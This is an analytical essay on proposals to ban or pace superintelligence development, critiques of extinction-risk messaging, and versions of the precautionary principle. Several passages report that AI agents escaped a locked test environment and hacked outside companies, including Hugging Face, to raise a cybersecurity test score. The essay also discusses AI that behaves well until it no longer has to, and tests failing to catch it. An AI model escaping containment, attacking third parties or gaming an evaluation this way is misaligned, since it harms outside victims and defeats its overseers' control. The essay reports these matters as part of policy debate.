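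The statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and right, according to the newsletter. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64 per cent of people in the organisers' own polling agreed with the statement, and only 5 per cent supported the status quo. But the organisers don't say how much agreement among scientists would count as consensus, or how the public would give its consent, so signatories could later disagree about whether the ban should end.

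In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, argue that companies grow AI systems by training them and can't choose the goals those systems end up with. They say a superintelligence would probably have goals that leave no room for people, and humanity wouldn't get a second try because it could outwit everyone.

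Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop anyone from building a superintelligence with present methods. Governments would monitor powerful computer chips, perhaps starting with anyone who owned more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also outlaw research into more efficient ways of training AI and, as a last resort, destroy an illegal data centre by force. Yudkowsky and Soares set no date for ending the ban, but they have suggested that people with enhanced intelligence might one day solve the problem.

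*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further still in one respect, because it sets no condition for lifting the ban. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

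Some employees of AI companies support the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. The newspaper described the bill as unlikely to pass Congress.

### A slower pace

Other employees of the same companies want only the ability to slow down. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said afterwards that developers might have to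 pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against its new capabilities.

A week after the disclosure, staff at the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories worry that companies will automate AI research and that the systems might then improve "beyond our ability to understand or control" them (quoted in SiliconANGLE). They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, but they don't yet ask any company to do so.

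Amodei asked for a slowdown in September, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, AI was now helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, he thought the attack on Hugging Face was a warning. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

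Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies, with help from their governments, would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

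In November he proposed legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises. Companies would have to assess the risks before training or using an advanced model, independent testers would examine it, and the government could block it. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop the next one. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) explains that Anthropic was already following a weaker version of this rule, with a 14-day wait. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

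| Demand | Hazard named | Action asked for | Condition for lifting it | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Altered bacteria escaping from laboratories | Containment to match the risk, and a few experiments postponed | Better evidence or better containment | Most recombinant DNA research |
| Joy, 2000 | Self-copying products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | Giving up the most dangerous research | None | Other science and engineering |
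| Adamala and colleagues, 2024 | Bacteria that escape immune defences | No creation or funding of mirror bacteria | Compelling evidence that the danger isn't extraordinary | Research on mirror-image molecules |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control of civilisation | Pause on training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | GPT-4 and weaker systems |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction from AI | Global priority, no specific action | None | Not stated |
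| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction from superintelligence | Worldwide treaty and monitoring of chips | No date | Technology that doesn't lead to superintelligence |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Lost jobs and freedoms, disempowerment, extinction | Prohibition on superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | AI tools |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated AI research that people can't control | Tools for slowing down later | Nothing to lift yet | Present development |
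| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | AI that could disempower humanity | Permanent ban, and a pause on other advanced AI | None for the ban, federal rules for the pause | AI that regulators approve |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Loss of control and misuse | Tests, evaluators and waiting periods | Passing the tests and waiting out the period | Training at a slower pace |

### Can someone want a ban and still favour technology?

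Opposing one technology is consistent with welcoming most others. Adamala builds synthetic cells for a living. The Future of Life Institute says AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity", but objects to a particular kind of AI that companies hope to build.

Yudkowsky and Soares are a harder test because they would restrict ordinary hardware and research that much of computing depends on, but their motive still isn't hostility to technology. Yudkowsky helped to found his institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, and changed his mind when he came to think that nobody knew how to make it safe. In a 2023 article for *Time*, he said he might exempt AI trained only to solve problems in biology, but would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban. He likes the technology but is willing to lose a lot of it, which would hurt people who need the medicines it could help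 develop.

The bill from Sanders and Casar could also apply more broadly than its name suggests. It defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The Future of Life Institute uses the term for a system that outperforms everyone at nearly everything. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", so a strict regulator might conclude that the law already covered products people use every day. The sponsors expect advanced AI to continue under federal approval, but what could continue would depend on how the agency read the definition.

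Sanders had earlier joined Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in proposing a moratorium on new AI data centres. This is a blunter measure, since the same data centre can run a medical research tool or a dangerous experiment. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei dismissed data centre bans, saying they wouldn't address the real concerns.

A permanent ban on superintelligence might also count as permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense, if humanity couldn't reach technological maturity without superintelligence. But a later Congress can repeal a law, so Bostrom's followers could support the bill as a delay, even though its sponsors describe the ban as permanent. His followers would have more reason to worry about a worldwide enforcement system that nobody could later undo.

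### Why others reject slowing down

President Trump rejects a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest between countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

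Amodei's proposal gives the Chinese suspicion some basis. He wants an agreement with China, but would restrict its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese government may see this as an invitation to slow down after falling behind, while the US government may see it as the only way to slow down without losing. Either government could believe the danger is real and still refuse to slow down first.

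The benefits of AI are another reason to keep developing it. Amodei believes it could help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right, each year of delay would mean many more deaths. Extinction would kill far more people, so slowing down could still be worthwhile, but only if people use the time to lower the risk.

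Amodei says the 2023 pause "made little sense" because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026 about how AI goes wrong, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

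This is a reasonable point about research, but the 2023 signatories also wanted to give governments time to act. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Amodei was himself complaining that legislation moves "very slowly" while AI advances at a "lightning pace". Starting on the rules earlier might have been useful, even if starting the experiments earlier would not have been.

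Some people would rather strengthen defences than slow AI as a whole. This is the main programme of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Amodei expects AI to be one of the best tools for defending against other AI.

### What Amodei changed his mind about

In January Amodei had called it untenable to stop AI development, or even to slow it substantially. He thought the method for building powerful AI was so simple that if one company stopped or slowed down, others would soon build it. If all the democracies did so, authoritarian states would carry on, and he saw no way to make them stop. He hoped at most for a slight moderation, in which democracies denied their rivals advanced chips and used some of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

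He also asked for "limited rules" at that stage, and warned against extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. But he thought there was a decent chance that stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" would one day justify much stronger measures. He later said that the faster progress and the Hugging Face attack had provided that evidence. In June he asked for compulsory tests, and in September he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models."

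He thinks slowing down has become more desirable because of the new evidence. The difficulty in January was whether it was possible. He now thinks it is, because outside evaluators could check whether companies were keeping their promises and the American lead is large enough to leave some time to spare. But the evaluators can help only where companies give them access. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories haven't given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets.

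In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can never reduce risks to "precisely zero", but that good choices could make them very small.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small part of the extra year or two he spoke of needing. A single company can't create that much time by itself, so the delay suggests that Anthropic is willing to slow down but doesn't solve the problem. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, doubts even that willingness. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models, and he wants people to judge the company by what it does.

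### Where the advocates contradict one another

Nobody in this debate asks for a world without hazards. Even Joy and supporters of the strictest AI bans would restrict particular technologies and leave most others alone. Advocates disagree about what would make it safe to continue, and a compromise on dates would not settle two of their disagreements.

One disagreement is about whether people can rely on tests to know when to stop. Amodei would let development continue as long as each model passed, so his plan depends on evaluators noticing a dangerous model before it does serious harm. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, reply that nobody knows how to do this reliably. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Yudkowsky and Soares are even more doubtful, because they expect a superintelligence to behave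 well until it no longer has to.

If the doubters are right, a slower pace only postpones the catastrophe unless researchers use the time to find better tests. But a complete halt would deprive researchers of experience that might lead to those tests, if Amodei is right. He accuses the most pessimistic writers of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. But his own confidence that companies can build AI safely is also a prediction, and Mowshowitz complains that he doesn't explain it. The attack on Hugging Face shows that present safeguards can fail badly, but not whether better ones would hold against a much more capable system.

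The other disagreement is about what to do while rivals keep developing AI. Amodei thinks a careful company should stay near the front because it can then set standards that others copy. He calls this a "race to the top" and says competitors have adopted safety practices after job candidates chose Anthropic because of them. Mowshowitz answers that the company also speeds up the race it wants to make safer, which Amodei admits, and that the standards are still far too low.

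Competition might matter less if everyone stopped together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would also accept an indefinite pause if it bound everybody. If he wouldn't, he disagrees with those who want a ban about the value and safety of AI itself, and a treaty with China would not resolve that disagreement.

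## What do critics say about how these risks are communicated, and are they right?

Many critics object more to how advocates talk about the danger than to what they demand. They say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that is already happening, makes them despair, can't be tested, and serves the interests of those who engage in it. Advocates also have reason to worry that the public thinks they want to remove every risk, rather than reduce the risk of catastrophe. Researchers have tested some of these complaints, mostly with messages about AI.

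### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found similar complaints elsewhere in the press. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, for example, wanted people to focus on misinformation, biased systems and lost privacy.

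Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers.

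Depending on the study, respondents then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
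|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing present harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about extinction without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In the first study, people also became more worried about present harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2. After correction, there was a 5.1 per cent probability of so large a change if the headlines had no effect, just above the usual cut-off of 5 per cent. But the fall didn't reappear in Study 3, a larger study that Hoes and Gilardi designed partly to replicate the first two. Independent researchers don't seem to have repeated the experiment yet.

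The experiment was also a fairly mild test, because people read five headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples only for ideology and gender. A rating scale also lets people rate every risk as serious, but a government with limited time or a foundation with limited money has to choose. Mowshowitz went too far in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* when he concluded from the experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

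The evidence about institutions is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Journalists pay more attention than researchers to tangible harms such as misuse and misinformation, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Present harms are clearly still part of public debate, but they might have received more attention if nobody had talked about extinction.

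An institution that defines its job as preventing catastrophe seems likely to be somewhat distracted from lesser harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that such a definition automatically gives research on those harms lower priority and leaves the people who understand them out of the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be such trade-offs. For instance, cleaning biased material out of training data might be urgent to someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, still treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulation as open questions.

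### Fear and fatalism

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks warnings of doom are themselves harmful. In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he points out that false alarms can be catastrophic. Americans' fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of nonexistent Iraqi nuclear weapons helped justify the invasion of 2003. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker adds that panic about suitcase nuclear bombs pushes governments into useless measures such as the mass collection of phone records.

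These cases show that a mistaken warning can do great harm. The warnings were also about an enemy, and such warnings encourage people to arm or attack, whereas warnings about laboratory accidents mostly encourage care. Warnings about AI can have either effect, because some politicians describe AI development as a race with China.

Pinker also thinks that people can worry about only so much, so exotic dangers may distract them from nuclear war and climate change, which he considers real and unsolved. He is most concerned that people who believe humanity is doomed will see no point in trying to save it.

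Pinker's evidence for this fatalism is a 2013 survey in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Most of the respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that, with the future so grim, people should concentrate on themselves and those they love. But Randle and Eckersley (2015), who ran the survey, report in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* that about half of all respondents agreed with this, so the pessimists may not have been very different from everyone else. Pinker doesn't mention that almost 80 per cent of respondents also agreed that people need to transform their worldview and way of life to create a better future. At least a quarter or so must have agreed with both statements. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether warnings caused anyone's pessimism.

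Torres, who wrote the history of the field with Beard, replied to Pinker in a detailed critique of one section of his book. Torres says there are no data to support the "collapse anxiety" that Pinker suggests is making Americans unhappy, and that fear can motivate people as well as cripple them. Torres joined the field partly out of such fear. Torres's own experience is weak evidence, since people crushed by the same warnings would be unlikely to write books about them. Torres also quotes Bostrom's early statement that the point is "not to wallow in gloom and doom" but to find ways to survive. Listeners may still despair, even if Bostrom didn't intend them to.

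There is better evidence that extinction is a poor theme for a campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

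Trippenbach and colleagues think one reason is that reminders of death make people defensive. Their results don't fit this very well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, and people in their focus groups kept bringing up teenagers whose suicides had been linked to chatbots. Their other suggestion, that people respond to dangers they can connect with their own lives, seems more plausible. It might also explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion, since many people alive then had seen bombed cities.

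The method ranks messages only against one another, so it can't show whether a message about extinction is better or worse than no message, or whether people would respond differently if it came with a practical remedy. The researchers also didn't check whether respondents went on to sign a petition. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, but their finding is unwelcome to many of their allies, who have built campaigns around extinction.

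*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a smaller study of 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book on extinction risk from AI. Their median estimate of the risk that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent after it. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them.

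As the estimates rose, the share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority went from 93 to 96 per cent, which is some evidence that fear doesn't quickly lead to fatalism. But these people had chosen to attend and nearly all of them agreed beforehand, so the result is weak evidence about how the public would respond, or about how anyone felt a month later. Thorstad gave advocates another reason not to exaggerate by showing that a high and lasting risk can weaken the case for reducing it.

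### Is there anything to test?

Some sceptics say that people who predict doom make up a mechanism when asked for one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records this complaint along with a comparison to religious belief.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) shares the advocates' worry but thinks it reasonable to demand a detailed argument. Nielsen gives the example of Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, who warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. They explained which materials would undergo fission, how this would lead to an explosion, and what American institutions should do about it. Nielsen thinks nobody can easily make such a case about superintelligence, because of three "persuasion paradoxes".

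Nobody can describe in detail a route to extinction that only a superintelligence could find, so it's fair not to insist that advocates specify the exact method. A bank manager can expect a skilled burglar to get past the alarm, even without knowing how, because burglars have beaten alarms before. Advocates need similar evidence for the steps of their argument, such as that AI systems pursue aims their makers didn't intend and get around safeguards. Researchers can test those steps now. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is evidence for some of them, though it doesn't show that a more capable system would kill everyone.

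Another paradox is that a warning strong enough to make people prevent a disaster can then look like a false alarm. In the 1990s computer scientists warned that many programs would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. People spent about $100 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong. Pinker calls the episode a panic, because many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either. Torres answers that the *New York Times* article Pinker cites found some of the concerns legitimate.

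Pinker is right to look at what happened to the people who didn't prepare, since that is how to check whether a warning that others heeded was justified. His conclusion may still be too strong, because the unprepared may have had fewer old programs or benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Even a strong argument doesn't always avert the danger. Roosevelt took the warning about nuclear weapons seriously, and the United States went on to build them.

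The last paradox is that the most convincing evidence would be a workable plan for killing everyone, which sensible people won't publish. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) describes how Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, told a writer that he knew of a bomb design "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". His remark inspired at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. But advocates can show dangerous details privately to sceptical experts and publish the reasons for concern without the instructions. Adamala and colleagues published their reasons for fearing mirror bacteria, and scientists who had hoped to make such bacteria gave up the work.

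Nielsen's paradoxes therefore excuse some missing detail about what a superintelligence would do, but they don't make weak evidence stronger. If they did, anybody could defend any prophecy by saying the proof was unknowable or secret. A vast possible harm may deserve attention even when it is unlikely, as the philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar*, but its size doesn't make it more probable.

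Nielsen admits that much of the writing on the subject has been "bombastic, overly speculative, or alarmist without being constructive". He compares the argument to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions from different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists reached a consensus a few decades later. Written arguments about AI haven't settled much among experts so far. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read articles about safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

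### Who benefits, and who gets heard?

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru distrusts warnings about extinction partly because some of the people giving them have invested heavily in AI companies. Talk of an all-powerful machine might attract investors and might help executives persuade governments to let them write their own rules.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that warnings about extinction have had these effects. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If they are right, the company probably did not think alarm was good for business.

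Nielsen calls self-interest "too glib" an explanation for either side's views. Several prominent people who warn about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, gave up the chance to make far more money by building it, and sceptics want to stay alive as much as anyone. But he thinks AI companies encourage the belief that alignment is the main answer, because aligned systems are easier to sell. If so, self-interest may influence which remedies people favour more than whether they believe in the danger. It can affect sceptics too. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta, which builds AI, when he expressed doubts about speculative predictions.

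Critics could also complain that people who worry about extinction crowd out those who don't. Swoboda and colleagues did find an imbalance in academic work. Scholars such as Bostrom had written books and papers about the risk from AI, while sceptics had mostly made their case in newspapers, blogs and interviews, and had published hardly any rigorous papers. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But he and his colleagues call the imbalance undesirable and set out the sceptics' arguments to reduce it.

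The imbalance doesn't show that anyone kept the sceptics out. They received plenty of press coverage, and people who think a danger is imaginary seldom want to spend years writing about it. Funders who worry about extinction may have widened the gap, but showing this would require evidence about rejected papers and grants. Some sceptics have written at length. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), for example, dismisses claims of existential risk as lacking empirical support and calls them a distraction from surveillance and the concentration of power.

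### Mistaking the aim

Some of the advocates' own phrases suggest that they want to remove all risk. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* allows for no degrees of danger. "Prevention", from the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, and Ord's "existential security" can both sound like a promise of complete safety, though Bostrom and Ord reject zero risk as a goal. People also often treat "safe" as a yes-or-no matter, while engineers who call a bridge safe mean that it is very unlikely to fall down. The 2023 statement on extinction used the more precise word "mitigating".

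Critics of doomsday talk can sound as absolute as the talk they criticize. Pinker ends his essay by looking forward to measures that would bring nuclear arsenals and carbon emissions "all the way down to zero". He doesn't want to abolish all risk, though, and he calls technology humanity's best hope of surviving natural disasters. His answer to the idea of a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "Don't build one". Yudkowsky and Soares ask for the same thing, but they disagree with him about whether anybody is likely to build it.

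In April 2025, Nielsen argued that people worried about AI put too much emphasis on alignment, because even an obedient system could give its users enormous destructive power. Some readers mistook this claim about priorities for an absolute one, that nobody should align AI at all. The misreading was common enough that he added a postscript in June to correct it.

This is only an anecdote, and it concerns readers who already knew a good deal about AI. Hoes and Gilardi, Trippenbach and colleagues and the organisers of the Harvard survey didn't ask people what they thought advocates wanted, so their results can't show how common the misunderstanding is. Researchers could easily find out by showing people the 2023 statement and asking whether its signatories would accept a one-in-a-million risk, and whether they would want to stop vaccine research.

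### Which criticisms hold up?

The best-supported criticism is that advocates often claim more than they can show. Nielsen concedes this even though he shares their fears. The message test also gives campaigners good reason to doubt that talk of extinction will move the American public. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments seem to weaken the idea that such talk makes individuals care less about present harms, and Pinker's survey gives little support to his claim about fatalism. The evidence on self-interest is mixed. It is still unclear whether warnings about extinction have drawn money and laws away from other problems, made people give up after years of hearing them, or kept sceptics from being heard. It is also unclear how many people think advocates want a world without risk.

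## How much precaution do large risks justify?

Advocates who accept some risk still have to say how much evidence of danger is enough to restrict a technology. Many treaties and laws address this question with a precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry". The principle appeals partly because of cases such as asbestos, where governments waited for proof of a link with lung disease that came too late to prevent a great deal of illness.

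The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural because there are many versions of the precautionary principle. Most combine a possible harm, a level of evidence and a response, and changing any of these gives a different principle. The two best-known versions come from a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro and a meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread, in Wisconsin.

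| | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Wingspread Statement, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects may remain unproven |
| Response | No postponing of cost-effective measures | Precautionary measures, with no mention of cost |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On whoever proposes the activity |

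Under the Rio version of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is not a good reason for doing nothing. A threat is itself a reason to act under the Wingspread version, and the people who want to go ahead have to make the case that it is safe.

### Can a principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions like Rio's. He calls them truisms, but useful ones because not everyone accepts them. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until it was certain to be a problem. Sunstein objects to the strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

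He objects that the strong precautionary principle rules out every course of action, including inaction. Long drug trials protect some patients from dangerous drugs but keep others waiting for drugs that would save them. A ban on nuclear power removes the chance of a meltdown but probably means burning more coal. When the US government considered lowering the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion, the change would have cost more than $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives. The expense might also have driven some people to dig private wells, where the water could contain far more arsenic. Someone who applied the strong principle to all these risks would have to oppose both the old limit and the new one.

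Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people look at one risk at a time. They mind losses more than they value equal gains, assume nature is kind, and worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less vivid ones, such as heatwaves. Someone who wanted to remove every visible hazard would make the same mistake of overlooking other risks.

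His objection works against any rule that takes effect at the mere possibility of harm, but it doesn't show that the risks of acting and not acting are equal. Giving up mirror bacteria might deprive people of some useful drugs, but nobody has suggested that going without the bacteria could wipe out most life on Earth. A workable principle therefore has to compare the possible harms of acting with those of not acting.

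### When should the worst case decide?

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend a strong precautionary principle by limiting where it applies. He started from maximin, the rule Bostrom rejects, which selects the option with the best worst-case outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with this rule using two options. One yields 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if the second is 99 per cent likely to yield 15.

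Borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner argued that maximin is reasonable when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- People care relatively little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic.

Buying insurance roughly fits these conditions, and Gardiner thought climate change did too. Gardiner (2004) had earlier explained why he distrusted the usual alternative of adding up costs and benefits in money. Economists discount future losses, often by several per cent a year. All the real estate in Denmark was worth about $238 billion, but at a discount rate of 5 per cent, losing it in 500 years would count as a loss of $6 today. Gardiner also quoted the economist Thomas Schelling as saying that if cutting emissions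 cost the United States 2 per cent of its output forever, average income would double by 2062 instead of 2060. On those figures, people would give up little to avoid an outcome that might be terrible.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. Hardly anyone opposes a cheap measure that is sure to prevent a catastrophe, and most policy disputes are about measures that are expensive or might not work. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also denies that Gardiner found what all sensible precautions have in common. Neither objection rules out his conditions as a description of when the worst case should determine the decision, but both suggest that such cases are rare.

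Steel's own solution is to require each precaution to pass the test that justified it, which he calls consistency. Suppose a rule bans anything that might possibly cause irreversible harm. Banning a new vaccine might also cause irreversible harm, so the rule would count against the ban too and could not justify it. People would need a version of the rule that required better evidence or a milder response. If several precautions pass, they should choose the least costly, which Steel calls efficiency. Together, consistency and efficiency make up what he calls proportionality.

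Some defenders of precaution have proposed a simpler answer to Sunstein: ignore any danger if the evidence for it falls below a fixed threshold. Steel points out that this fails whenever the evidence that the precaution itself would cause harm also meets the threshold. His consistency test handles such cases because it applies to the precaution's harms as well as to the original danger. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which people defended as a precaution. If every version of the precautionary principle that supported the war would also have counted against it, the principle couldn't justify the war.

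However, Steel lets people adjust the harm, the evidence and the response to suit the case, so two careful officials could choose different versions and reach different answers. His test identifies precautions that undermine themselves, but it doesn't determine how much safety is worth.

### Ruin and ordinary loss

In 2014, Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, and four colleagues, including Rupert Read, argued that the precautionary principle should apply only to ruin, meaning harm from which a whole system, such as humanity or the biosphere, could not recover. They thought societies should weigh smaller or local harms in the ordinary way.

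A hypothetical bet shows why ruin is different from smaller losses. In each round, a gambler has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 10 per cent of their wealth and a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it. Average wealth grows by 8.9 per cent a round, but the chance of still having any money is about 37 per cent after 100 rounds and less than 1 per cent after 500. The average keeps growing only because a few lucky gamblers become enormously rich. If the bad outcome took only 10 per cent of the gambler's wealth, almost anybody who kept playing would do well. Humanity is like a single gambler, with no luckier players to make up for its loss.

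Taleb and his colleagues concluded that people should accept no avoidable risk of ruin, however good the odds look each time. They wanted severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can spread around the world, but didn't think this principle ruled out small-scale nuclear power, where an accident does limited damage.

Their arithmetic is correct, but repeated exposure doesn't have to end in ruin if the risk keeps falling, as it does in Ord's example. Giving up a technology may not end the exposure if people needed it to stop a pandemic. The argument also can't show which activities carry a risk of ruin. The US National Academies reviewed genetically modified crops in 2016 and found no substantiated evidence that eating them was riskier than eating conventional ones. That doesn't settle what the crops might do to ecosystems, but anyone who compares planting them to playing Russian roulette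 needs some evidence that planting them could cause ruin.

### One choice under several rules

Suppose a government can let companies develop a new technology now, delay it for ten years of testing, or abandon it. The technology is either safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, the tests will reveal this, and people will give it up, losing only the cost of the tests. The invented scores below compare each result with never trying the technology, and −1,000 stands for a catastrophe.

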